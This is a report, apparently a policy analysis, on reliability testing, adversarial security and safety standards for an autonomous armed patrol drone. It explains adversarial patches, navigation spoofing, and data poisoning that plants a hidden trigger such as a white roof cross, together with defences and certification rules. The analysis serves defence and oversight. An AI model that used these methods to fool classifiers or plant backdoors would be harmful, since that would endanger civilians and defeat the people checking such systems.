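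Flying over the same parked lorry 299 times in one afternoon does not give 299 independent trials, because a classifier that recognises the lorry on the first pass will probably recognise it on the rest. Testers get closer to independence by varying the vehicles, ground, weather and time of day. In war, however, failures can come in groups. An enemy may move supplies in a convoy of 40 lorries of one unfamiliar type, and a classifier that mistakes one for an armoured vehicle may well mistake them all.

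The conditions are also likely to change. Smoke from burning buildings may cover the valley, farmers may weld steel plates to their tractors for protection, and a unit trained in summer may fight in snow. Results from the desert range apply only to the extent that these changes do not affect the classifier. An enemy also looks for inputs that make the weapon fail, so failures are no longer random. Vehicle testing also needs representative conditions. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the required driving distance depends on a separate argument that the test routes sufficiently cover hazardous situations, including unknown ones.

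Software updates are perhaps the most awkward problem, because they are meant to improve the weapon but can make earlier test results out of date. If developers retrain the classifier every month, the 299 flights tested last month's version. Strictly, the army would have to restart the count from zero. At 20 flights a day, it would need 15 days to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, and 150 days for 1 in 1,000. To carry over some of the earlier results, it needs a reason to believe that the update did not affect the function in question.

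Testers also have to know whether each trial succeeded. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answer can take much longer than running the program. Someone knows what every object on a test range is, but perhaps nobody does after a strike behind enemy lines. Combat use may therefore add many flights to the record but few reliable results.

### Failures too rare to observe

At 20 flights a day, it would take about 41 years without a failure to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 flights. Civil aviation sets much stricter limits for some of its software. Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, or roughly ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, which would still give them only a poor estimate of the rate.

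Butler and Finelli also examine reliability-growth models, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then project the trend forward. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six recorded stages. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. But rare bugs take a long time to appear, and finding the twenty-third alone would take an expected 340,000 years of testing. They also doubt that a trend observed at moderate failure rates would hold at very low ones.

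They allow a partial exception for systems that receive input only rarely, where testing takes a manageable amount of time if each test runs much faster than real time. A program that handles one input a day, with tests lasting a tenth of a second, would need an expected 1.3 years of testing. This may help with the patrol drone, because a computer can show the classifier recorded or simulated scenes far faster than a drone can fly over real ones. But the scenes still have to be varied and realistic, and someone has to label them correctly.

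Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Trials of the patrol drone can still establish failure rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which may be the relevant rates for an individual strike. The limit matters more for a rare event with very large consequences, such as an air defence battery attacking an airliner.

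Self-driving cars show how long it can take to demonstrate a low failure rate, even with intensive use. In 2013, US road traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial and use the formula above to find that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, having an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating this would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury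 rate.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is nearly the distance in the 275-million-mile calculation, but that calculation allows no deaths, and the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The evidence is much stronger for more frequent events. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, though it publishes the data behind them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had a 68 per cent lower rate of crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police between 2021 and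 2024.

Waymo's results also apply only under stated conditions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also combines miles from many software releases, because dividing them by release would leave too little data for firm conclusions. It uses a separate safety process to decide whether each new release is ready. An army would have the same problem but worse, because it would have far fewer flights, and it cannot collect millions of realistic attacks in peacetime the way a taxi company collects miles.

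### Adding earlier evidence

The calculations so far leave out what engineers knew about the drone before its first trial. The engineers had probably run simulations, inspected the design and tested an earlier version. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a starting probability, called the prior, and adjust it as trial results come in.

Suppose the drone is sound, failing once in 10,000 flights, or has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in 50. A reviewer thinks, from the earlier evidence, that there is a 10 per cent chance of the fault. The drone then completes 100 flights without a failure. A sound drone would do this 99 per cent of the time and a faulty one about 13 per cent. The reviewer multiplies each figure by its starting probability, which gives 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the sound drone and 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.013 for the faulty one. The probability of the fault is now 0.013 /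 (0.891 + 0.013), or about 1.5 per cent. A more sceptical reviewer who began at 50 per cent would reach 12 per cent after the same flights.

A common version of the method counts earlier evidence as a number of trials already flown. If the simulations are worth 200 failure-free flights, the army needs only about 100 real ones to claim, with 95 per cent probability, a failure rate below 1 in 100. If they are worth only 20, it needs about 280. The number of real flights required therefore depends on someone's judgement of how much a simulated flight is worth.

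*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends this approach. Its author and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers already had. The message argues that this is more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

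Critics doubt that engineers can use evidence from development to put a defensible number on reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a technical document that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how fast programmers find defects, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. If so, a careful development process is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but engineers cannot use it to calculate how many.

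The criticism is most serious for very low failure rates. To claim a rate of 1 in 100,000 after 3,000 failure-free flights, the army would need a prior equivalent to almost 297,000 more flights, so 99 per cent of the evidence would come from the prior. For a claim of 1 in 100, the army could reasonably use Bayesian methods to reduce the number of test flights, especially if it also publishes the result under a sceptical prior, because a conclusion that holds only under an optimistic prior is not a good basis for approving a weapon.

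### A thousand drones with one model

Engineers often achieve very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. For example, a drone might attack only when two classifiers agree that the target is an armoured vehicle. If each classifier mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake together once in a million times.

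Software errors are often not independent, even when different people write the programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, perhaps because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Joint failures that occurred once every ten million hours would also be hard to rule out, because testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see one. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures may also tend to fail together, so an army should measure how often they do before it relies on the one-in-a-million figure.

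Copies of a single model have even more in common, so they can all make errors on the same day, as in the earlier comparison of 100 soldiers with 100 drones. This also means that a test can include fewer independent trials than flights. A thousand flights on one clear afternoon test the airframes and motors a thousand times, but they test the classifier's response to that afternoon's light roughly once.

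A single drone's failure rate is not enough to estimate how many drones could fail on the same day, because failures can share a cause. If a thousand drones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong object on a daily flight, and the failures are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day less than once in a million days. If one shared cause triggers every failure, all thousand will fail together about once in 1,000 days.

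Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the risk of autonomous weapons is different in kind. He measures a weapon's "damage potential" by the harm it could do before a person can correct it, which depends on its ammunition, speed, range and the time until someone steps in. He compares two hypothetical radar-hunting drones with the same targeting software. If the software begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the operator of a semi-autonomous drone can refuse the next attack, while a fully autonomous drone may continue until it runs out of missiles.

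Scharre adds up the damage that all weapons of the same type in operation at once could do, because they are likely to share a flaw. A thousand patrol drones with two missiles each could make 2,000 wrong strikes before they land. He warns of mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Because soldiers' mistakes vary more, he thinks a fleet of autonomous weapons could be more dangerous than human-controlled ones even if each autonomous weapon fails less often.

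One of his examples involves ordinary aircraft software. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the aircraft were nearly lost. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it.

The main reply to Scharre is that developers can also correct shared software everywhere at once. An army cannot be as sure of teaching a thousand soldiers what one of them learned yesterday. Car companies already make corrections on this scale. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites Reuters reports from May 2025 that Waymo recalled 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions and that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, agreed to a software recall after a crash in Las Vegas. Scharre accepts that an army could correct an autonomous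 weapon before sending it on further missions.

How much this helps depends on whether the drones encounter the flaw at different times or all at once. If the classifier mistakes one rare model of lorry for an armoured vehicle, the drones will meet that lorry at different times, and the first wrong strike can serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. If a certain kind of morning light causes the mistake, the whole fleet may fail before anyone has a report to act on, as the F-22s did at the date line. The correction also creates a new version that has not been through trials, and a faulty update would reach every drone as quickly as a good one.

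An army can reduce these risks by installing each update on a few drones first and by limiting how many drones with the same version fly at once. If 50 are in the air instead of 1,000, they can make at most 100 wrong strikes instead of 2,000, whatever their failure rate.

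## Security against deliberate interference

A failure rate is an average over some mix of conditions. An enemy can choose the conditions in which a drone fails, so a government has to require security separately from reliability.

### How a rare failure becomes a repeatable one

Suppose again that the patrol drone's classifier mistakes one civilian object in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle. Trials measured that rate in ordinary traffic, but an enemy who finds just one of these errors can reproduce it deliberately. If a tarpaulin roped down in a certain way makes the classifier mistake a lorry for a troop carrier, the enemy can cover 40 worthless lorries the same way. The classifier would then misidentify nearly all of them, and 20 drones with two missiles each could fire all their missiles at the lorries.

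An attacker may not need long to find a scene that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier errs once in 1,000 pictures, someone who recovers a crashed drone and shows it random pictures of traffic would need 1,000 of them, on average, to get the first mistake. They would have a 95 per cent chance of getting one within about 3,000 pictures, which would take five minutes at ten pictures a second. The army needed about 3,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate that error rate. If the classifier erred once in a million pictures, the search would take a little over a day on average. A skilled attacker would not search at random, so could find a mistake sooner.

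This calculation overstates what an attacker could do, because an error on an on-screen image may not occur with a real object in the field. Many errors depend on a chance combination of light and angle that nobody could recreate, but the failure rate does not indicate how many. Because the system is deterministic, an enemy who can recreate the conditions that caused an error can reproduce it, just as investigators can.

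### Jamming and false navigation signals

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and can cut the patrol drone's link to its operator, its satellite navigation or both. Spoofing feeds the drone a false navigation signal, from which it calculates the wrong position. Attackers can use this to steer a drone into hostile territory and capture it, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Spoofing an armed drone can be worse, because the code that blocks the weapon outside the marked area relies on the calculated position. If that position is five kilometres out, the code can work as specified and still let the drone search for targets over a village.

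A standard can require navigation signals that carry a cryptographic code, which the receiver checks before using them. The survey rates this method as effective against all types of spoofing and cheap to run, but it depends on infrastructure and is available to few civilian users, which matters for armies that build drones from commercial parts. Stealthy spoofing remains hard to detect. The survey recommends research into drones that compare their observations with each other, and into flight controls that change the level of autonomy when they detect signs of spoofing. Comparing observations would help less if every drone in the group received the same false signal.

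The standard also has to specify what the patrol drone does when a signal is jammed, because authentication does not restore the signal. The drone could lock its weapon and fly by camera and compass to a preset point. Testers can check this by cutting each signal at every stage of a mission. The US directive on autonomy already bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail.

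The military objection to a drone that returns home when jammed is that it gives the enemy a cheap defence. The ten Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked instead. If an army wants that behaviour, it should test and approve the drone as an autonomous weapon, because an enemy can make it operate as one by jamming it.

### Deceptive objects and images

An enemy can also change what the camera sees instead of attacking the radio. Dummy tanks are an old method, and a newer one is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted until an image detector misses or misreads the object carrying it. Researchers have studied these patches in both aerial and ground-level images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Den Hollander and colleagues on patches as camouflage against aerial detection, and work by Du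 and colleagues on physical attacks against a detector for aerial images.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists three defences that scored between 88 and 94 per cent on standard image collections, against types of patch that researchers had already described. But an enemy who knows the defence can design a new pattern around it. When *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences under such "adaptive" attacks, many did much worse. SAC, which tries to find the patch and remove it, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up relatively well. The sturdier defences used complex or partly random models, or looked for features that a patch cannot lose without becoming less effective. A rule requiring strictly deterministic software might therefore exclude some of the better defences.

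Defences can also fail in physical trials. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothing defeated several defences in the physical world, so an army that combines defences cannot assume that an enemy needs a separate attack for each. Detectors can also be trained on adversarial patches, but *PBCAT* (2025) warns that training on patches alone does not protect well against other physical attacks.

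Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits will succeed. One example, DetectorGuard, raises an alert when signs of an object in the picture do not match the detector's output. The 2025 survey of defences reports that it performs almost as well as an unprotected detector when there is no attack. *PBCAT*, however, finds that provable methods in general work only against very small changes and run slowly. The proof also does not cover attacks that exceed its limits, such as one using a larger tarpaulin.

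DetectorGuard's proof concerns patches that hide an object. The opposite attack, which makes a bus look like a troop carrier, is more dangerous for civilians. The patrol drone should hold fire when there is an alert. An enemy could then protect real tanks by provoking alerts, but a commander may well prefer missing the tanks to striking a bus.

These studies are good evidence that defences fail against attackers who have studied them. They do not give a failure rate for a drone 300 metres above a dusty valley. To find that out, an army would have to build the deceptive objects and fly the drone over them.

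### Testing against people who adapt

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The failure-rate formula does not apply to the results, because 299 unsuccessful attempts by one team are not 299 independent trials. The same people made all of them with the same ideas, and a more skilled team might succeed quickly.

A standard can instead specify what the attackers in a test are given. For the patrol drone, it might require that five specialists get a working drone, a copy of the classifier, a description of its defences and six weeks, and that they be allowed to change tactics after each attempt. They need the description because a test in which the attackers know nothing about the defences mostly measures how well the army keeps secrets. The report would then state what they tried, which attacks worked and how often those worked again under different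 light. These results are weaker evidence than a failure rate, but they let a reviewer compare two drones that faced the same effort.

*Accelerated Mission Software*, the US Department of War's September 2026 software instruction, requires continuous or periodic adversarial security testing and separate periodic tests by independent government teams. The adversarial testing targets source code repositories, the automated systems that build and deliver software, and running applications. A drone could pass this testing without anyone putting a deceptive object, such as a painted lorry, in front of its camera, so the operational tests have to include one.

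### Corrupted data and compromised suppliers

An enemy may tamper with a classifier's training data before the army receives the system. For example, if the developers buy 200,000 labelled pictures, someone at the supplier could slip in 300 of armoured vehicles with a white cross on the roof, labelled "lorry". The finished classifier might do well on every ordinary test and still ignore any tank with a white cross. Three thousand test flights over unmarked vehicles would not reveal the flaw.

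A standard can require a record of where each batch of pictures came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. It can also require people to inspect a sample. Checking a random 1 per cent of the pictures gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 300 corrupted pictures (1 − 0.99^300). A tank labelled "lorry" is easy to spot, but subtler corruption, with labels that look correct, could go undetected despite both checks. The record would still help investigators trace the damage afterwards.

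Ordinary software can also arrive compromised. The September instruction requires a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, and a verifiable history of how developers built the program. If someone discovers a flaw in a video library, the army can look up which drones use that library. Buyers must also consider whether a foreign adversary could influence a supplier, and whether an open-source project belongs to an established foundation or to a small, unaudited group.

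Signatures and histories show who supplied the software, but not whether the supplier's own systems had been compromised. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders put malicious code into updates that the company then signed and sent to customers as usual. Installing updates on a few drones first and keeping the previous version ready also help against such attacks.

### How officials authorise AI components

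Before a US military system goes into operation, an authorising official reviews its security evidence and accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how AI fits into this process, including in autonomous vehicles and other weapons. The official authorises an AI model as part of the system that runs it, not separately. The developers assess the model and add the evidence, such as its origin, training history and test results, to that system's file. For the patrol drone, the official would authorise the drone's computer system, with the classifier's evidence in the same file.

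A new model in an approved system typically needs an assessment but no new authorisation, unless the authorising official decides that the risk has changed. Monthly retraining could therefore continue under one authorisation. The guide calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, but the department acknowledges that no single set of security criteria is enough for every model. Authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although they should take the performance figures into account. A classifier that a tarpaulin can fool has both a performance problem and a security problem, so someone has to make sure that the offices responsible for performance and security do not each leave it to the other.

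The September instruction also classes code written by AI tools as "unverified input", programmers' term for outside data that a program must check before relying on it. AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and developers remain fully accountable for it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this as a hint that individuals could have to answer for failures.

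The rule that a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code would cover the lines that lock the patrol drone's weapon outside its area. It fits the classifier less well, because no reviewer can read the classifier's numbers as code. For AI-enabled capabilities, the instruction also requires setting measurable performance benchmarks, meeting them before deployment and monitoring them in use. Developers must also record the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". That wording clearly covers a coding assistant, but less clearly covers the pictures used to train the classifier.

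The instruction exempts most research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. This lets small teams experiment quickly, but a prototype drone may reach the Army with months of AI-written code and no record of which tool wrote which parts.

The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, gave the Pentagon until mid-June 2026 to adopt a security policy for AI that covers tampering with models and attacks through suppliers. A report on current practice was due to the armed services committees by 31 August. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for trained models and the data behind them, which the Pentagon will write into contracts. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development. Where feasible, the framework should build on an existing certification scheme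 for contractors, but the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase on 13 July 2026.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology is still preparing the detailed controls by adapting its general security catalogue to AI. The project has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026. The most recent document the institute listed for it that month was an outline from January.

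An ally that buys the patrol drone has to make its own decision, and needs the evidence file to do so. In May 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly published *AI Data Security*, non-binding guidance that recommends tracking where data comes from and digitally signing trusted versions.

### The command link and the remote shut-off

An enemy who seizes a drone's command link can give the drone orders. The usual protection is an authenticated link. Each command carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a counter that lets the drone reject old commands that an enemy has recorded and sent again. Testers can check that the drone ignores commands with an invalid code or an old counter value. The protection fails if the enemy steals the key or breaks into the ground station, and it does not prevent jamming.

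This makes a remote shut-off harder to judge. The case for one is strong. An operator who sees an ambulance enter the valley can prevent a strike with a single command. If a thousand drones share a flaw, the army can stop all of them after the first wrong strike, which greatly reduces what Scharre calls their damage potential.

The case against a remote shut-off is that anyone who can imitate its commands can disarm the fleet in the middle of a battle. Soldiers relying on the drones could die. The software that reads incoming messages may also contain a flaw that lets an intruder do more than switch the drone off. An enemy who can jam the link may block the real command when the army most needs it. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna. If so, nobody could have jammed its link or taken it over, but its operators could not have called it back either.

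A remote shut-off is worth having if f × q × H is greater than s × L, where f is the chance that a fault makes a shut-off necessary, q is the chance that the command gets through, H is the harm it would prevent, s is the chance that an enemy gains control of the shut-off, and L is the resulting loss. Heavy enemy jamming lowers q and therefore the benefit, but an enemy who has stolen the key can still use the shut-off by pausing the jamming to send the command.

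Engineers can design the system to reduce s and L. They could add a separate, very simple receiver that can only cut power to the weapon, so an intruder using it could disarm the drone but never give it a target. Giving each group of 50 drones its own key would stop one stolen key from grounding a thousand. The drone could also lock its weapon unless it receives a new permission every ten minutes, which limits the harm when the link fails but lets any jammer disarm it.

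For a patrol drone near villages, H is large and a receiver that can only disarm the drone is probably worth the risk. Over empty desert with enemy armour and heavy jamming, an army could reasonably omit the receiver and instead limit the drone to a small area and a short time. Neither limit needs a radio link, but the area limit still depends on navigation that an enemy cannot easily falsify.

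## Safety standards and how far they fit learned software

An official who has a drone's failure rate and security test results still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Safety standards set out how engineers should inform that decision, and they take two main approaches. Some prescribe the analysis and testing developers must do, and require more of it for software that could do more harm. Others let developers choose their methods but require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed both approaches for software that people write line by line, and neither fully suits learned software such as a classifier.

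### MIL-STD-882, from hazard to required work

The American safety review follows the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which starts with hazards, the conditions that could lead to unintentional death, injury or damage. Engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more, and critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal hazards include those that could injure someone badly enough to miss a day of work, and negligible hazards are those that could cause only milder harm.

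Engineers rate the risk of a mechanical hazard by combining its severity with its probability. Suppose a worn latch could drop a missile from the patrol drone during take-off. The severity is catastrophic because the missile could kill a member of the ground crew. If the engineers consider this unlikely but possible during the drone's life, the standard's matrix rates the risk as serious. If they can show that it is improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, the rating falls to medium.

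Software gets different treatment, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the failure probability of a single software function from historical data. In place of probability, engineers classify how much control the software has over dangerous equipment, and how much chance a person or an independent mechanism has to intervene. Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the minimum work. For a hazard that could kill, the results for the patrol drone would be roughly as follows:

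| What the software does | Control category | Criticality index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Attacks, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to stop it | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| Proposes each attack to an operator, with redundant, independent safeguards | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
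| Gives the operator background information only | 4, influential | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |

Adding an abort button may move the drone from category 1 to category 2, but the required work stays the same because both categories have index 1 when people could die. Requiring an operator's approval does not necessarily reduce that work either. If the operator sees only the picture that misled the classifier, the safeguards are hardly independent, and the drone probably stays in category 2. The safety standard also defines "semi-autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09, so a drone with an abort button can be semi-autonomous under the standard and autonomous under the directive.

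The directive does not cover the unarmed version of the drone, which radios coordinates to an artillery battery, but the safety standard does, because its minimum requirements apply to any Department of Defense system.

A high criticality index does not prohibit anything, but developers who leave out some of the work for index 1 must record a high risk. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so the responsible authority can accept the risk. A representative of the future users must also agree.

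The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that make it less severe or less likely, engineered safety features, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, developers should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone. An army that knows its classifier mistakes buses for troop carriers should therefore not field the patrol drone with only an instruction to keep away from bus routes.

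The top severity category, "catastrophic", begins at a single death. It covers both a strike that kills one driver and a fault that makes a thousand drones attack buses on the same morning, so the scale gives no extra weight to the failures shared across many systems that Scharre warns about.

Index 1 suits the code that locks the weapon outside the patrol area, since an engineer can read it. The classifier's numbers also count as software, because the standard's definition includes the data a computer needs for its task, but the standard contains no guidance on machine learning. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's command for naval aircraft, argued in slides that expectations of an AI system have to include a likelihood of success. That requires a probability, which the standard does not use for software. Testers can measure it for a classifier, but they would need about three million independent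 trials without a failure to support a rating of "improbable" with 95 per cent confidence.

### The version in force and the joint weapons review

The current text, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 standard with amendments called Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a 1 May supplement to its safety rules, still cites that version. DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm. Programmes must now identify requirements for reducing such harm, write them into the system's specification and pass them on to subcontractors.

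A larger revision may follow. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). If the department decided to keep the standard, the Air Force planned to publish revision F and then decide what revision G would contain. Neither revision had replaced the current text by mid-2026.

Weapons that the services might use in joint operations also go through a joint weapons safety review. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes the procedure at the time. The service that wants the weapon first weighs its hazards against its benefits. It then sets out in the requirements document what troops need in order to store, handle, transport and use the weapon safely, and reviewers decide whether to endorse it.

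The initial review should be complete before full engineering development begins. At that stage, the patrol drone's developers may not have gathered all the training pictures, so reviewers can assess the planned safeguards but not much of how the classifier used in flight will behave. A later review would have to cover that, and under the Pentagon's September 2026 limits on repeated safety reviews, someone would have to decide whether a newly trained model is a material change.

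### DO-178C, tracing and code coverage

Civil aviation has a more detailed version of the same approach. DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, divides aircraft software into five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements. This exposes unimplemented requirements and code with no corresponding requirement. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run.

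Suppose one line of the patrol drone's code locks the weapon if the drone is outside its area or its time has run out. At level C, the tests have to execute that line. At level B, they also have to make the whole condition come out both true and false. At level A, they have to show that each part of the condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests:

- inside the area with time left, when the weapon should be unlocked
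- outside the area with time left, when it should be locked
- inside the area with no time left, when it should also be locked

If a programmer had forgotten the time check, the third test would reveal it.

An image classifier is usually a neural network, which passes a picture through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results and, in one common design, outputs zero if the total is negative. The same few lines of code do this for every unit, so a single picture runs practically all of them. It also takes both branches, because some totals are positive and others negative. A second picture, on the other side of the attack threshold, would nearly complete the coverage of the code. The developers could achieve the same coverage with an untrained network full of random numbers, because how well a classifier works depends entirely on its numbers.

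Researchers have tried to adapt the idea. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which counts the units in a neural network that become active at least once during testing. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage tended to produce test sets that revealed fewer defects and contained pictures that looked less natural.

Tracing has a similar problem. The requirement to recognise armoured vehicles corresponds to all the network's numbers at once, and an engineer cannot point to the ones that make it ignore buses. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two bodies writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes the same gap, in which the machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the system is supposed to do.

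DO-178C is still useful for the code around the network. Developers can use it to check that the drone loads the approved model, does the arithmetic correctly and obeys the weapon lock.

### Defence Standard 00-056 and UL 4600

Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the January 2005 issue of Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes and instead made suppliers justify their systems with explicit arguments in a safety case. The current issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show that the system is safe for a particular use and setting. A safety case for flying the patrol drone over desert would therefore not cover flying it over a town.

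The contractor and the ministry must reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. The contractor writes the safety case, but only an accountable person can judge whether the remaining risk meets this test.

The contractor must provide diverse evidence, so that one mistaken result does not undermine the whole argument. It must also do engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, engineers must determine whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence. They must also consider harm from functions that work normally. The Patriot's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles would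 have been a good candidate for this kind of review. A command summary gives the officers who will use the system a list of the assumptions and limits behind the safety case.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers may be unable to trace safety requirements into machine-learning software. The contractor must then supply other arguments that the system meets the requirements. This spares developers from reporting meaningless code coverage figures. But the ministry does not specify what kind of argument would be enough, so two contractors could offer very different evidence for the same classifier.

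UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, gives developers more help. It too requires a safety case, and it gives long lists of what the case must address, including the quality of training data. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use that would show if part of the safety case was wrong. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate or a required number of test miles.

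### A short safety case for the patrol drone

The developers might claim that version 4 of the drone is acceptably safe for two-hour daytime flights over a named stretch of open desert. They would need at least five supporting claims:

1. The drone attacks only inside its area and within its time limit. The evidence is a code review, full coverage of the weapon lock, and flights with jammed and false navigation signals.
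2. The missiles cannot launch or fall off on the ground. The evidence is a hazard analysis and tests of the release mechanism.
3. Under trial conditions, the drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than one flight in 100. The evidence is 299 independent flights without a failure.
4. Conditions in use match those of the trials. The evidence is a survey of local traffic, weather limits, and intelligence about enemy decoys.
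5. The harm is tolerable even when the classifier is wrong. The evidence is the limit of two missiles and an estimate of how many civilians are normally in the area.

Claim 4 is the weakest because it is a forecast about traffic, weather and an enemy who will try to make it false. If the forecast is wrong, the trial results behind claim 3 no longer apply, and refugees moving through the area could make claim 5 false as well.

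Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the other four claims and 70 per cent confident in claim 4. If the claims were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.95^4 × 0.70, or about 57 per cent. These figures are only judgements, but they show where more work would help. If thousands of extra test flights made claim 3 certain, the total would rise only to 60 per cent, whereas raising claim 4 to 90 per cent would bring it to 73 per cent.

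The developers could also attach a performance indicator to claim 4, such as the number of vehicles the classifier flags per flight. If that number was about two in the trials but is nine on each of the first flights in the real area, either there is far more armour than expected or the conditions have changed. The army should then ground the drones until someone has looked at the pictures.

### ISO 21448 and the aviation work on machine learning

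ISO 21448, published for road vehicles in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, whereas much safety engineering deals with parts that fail. Under the standard, developers look for weaknesses in a function and for the conditions that trigger them. When the patrol drone mistook the lorry for a tank, the trigger was the strip of shadow, and the weakness was the classifier's excessive response to it. The developers could retrain the classifier or restrict the drone to hours without long shadows. They would also have to search for hazardous scenes they did not yet know about, until they could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

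The standard does not cover cyberattacks, which are left to other standards, and it addresses foreseeable misuse mainly by drivers and passengers. An army that adopted it would also have to account for an enemy who deliberately tries to fool the system, even by means as simple as covering an object with a tarpaulin.

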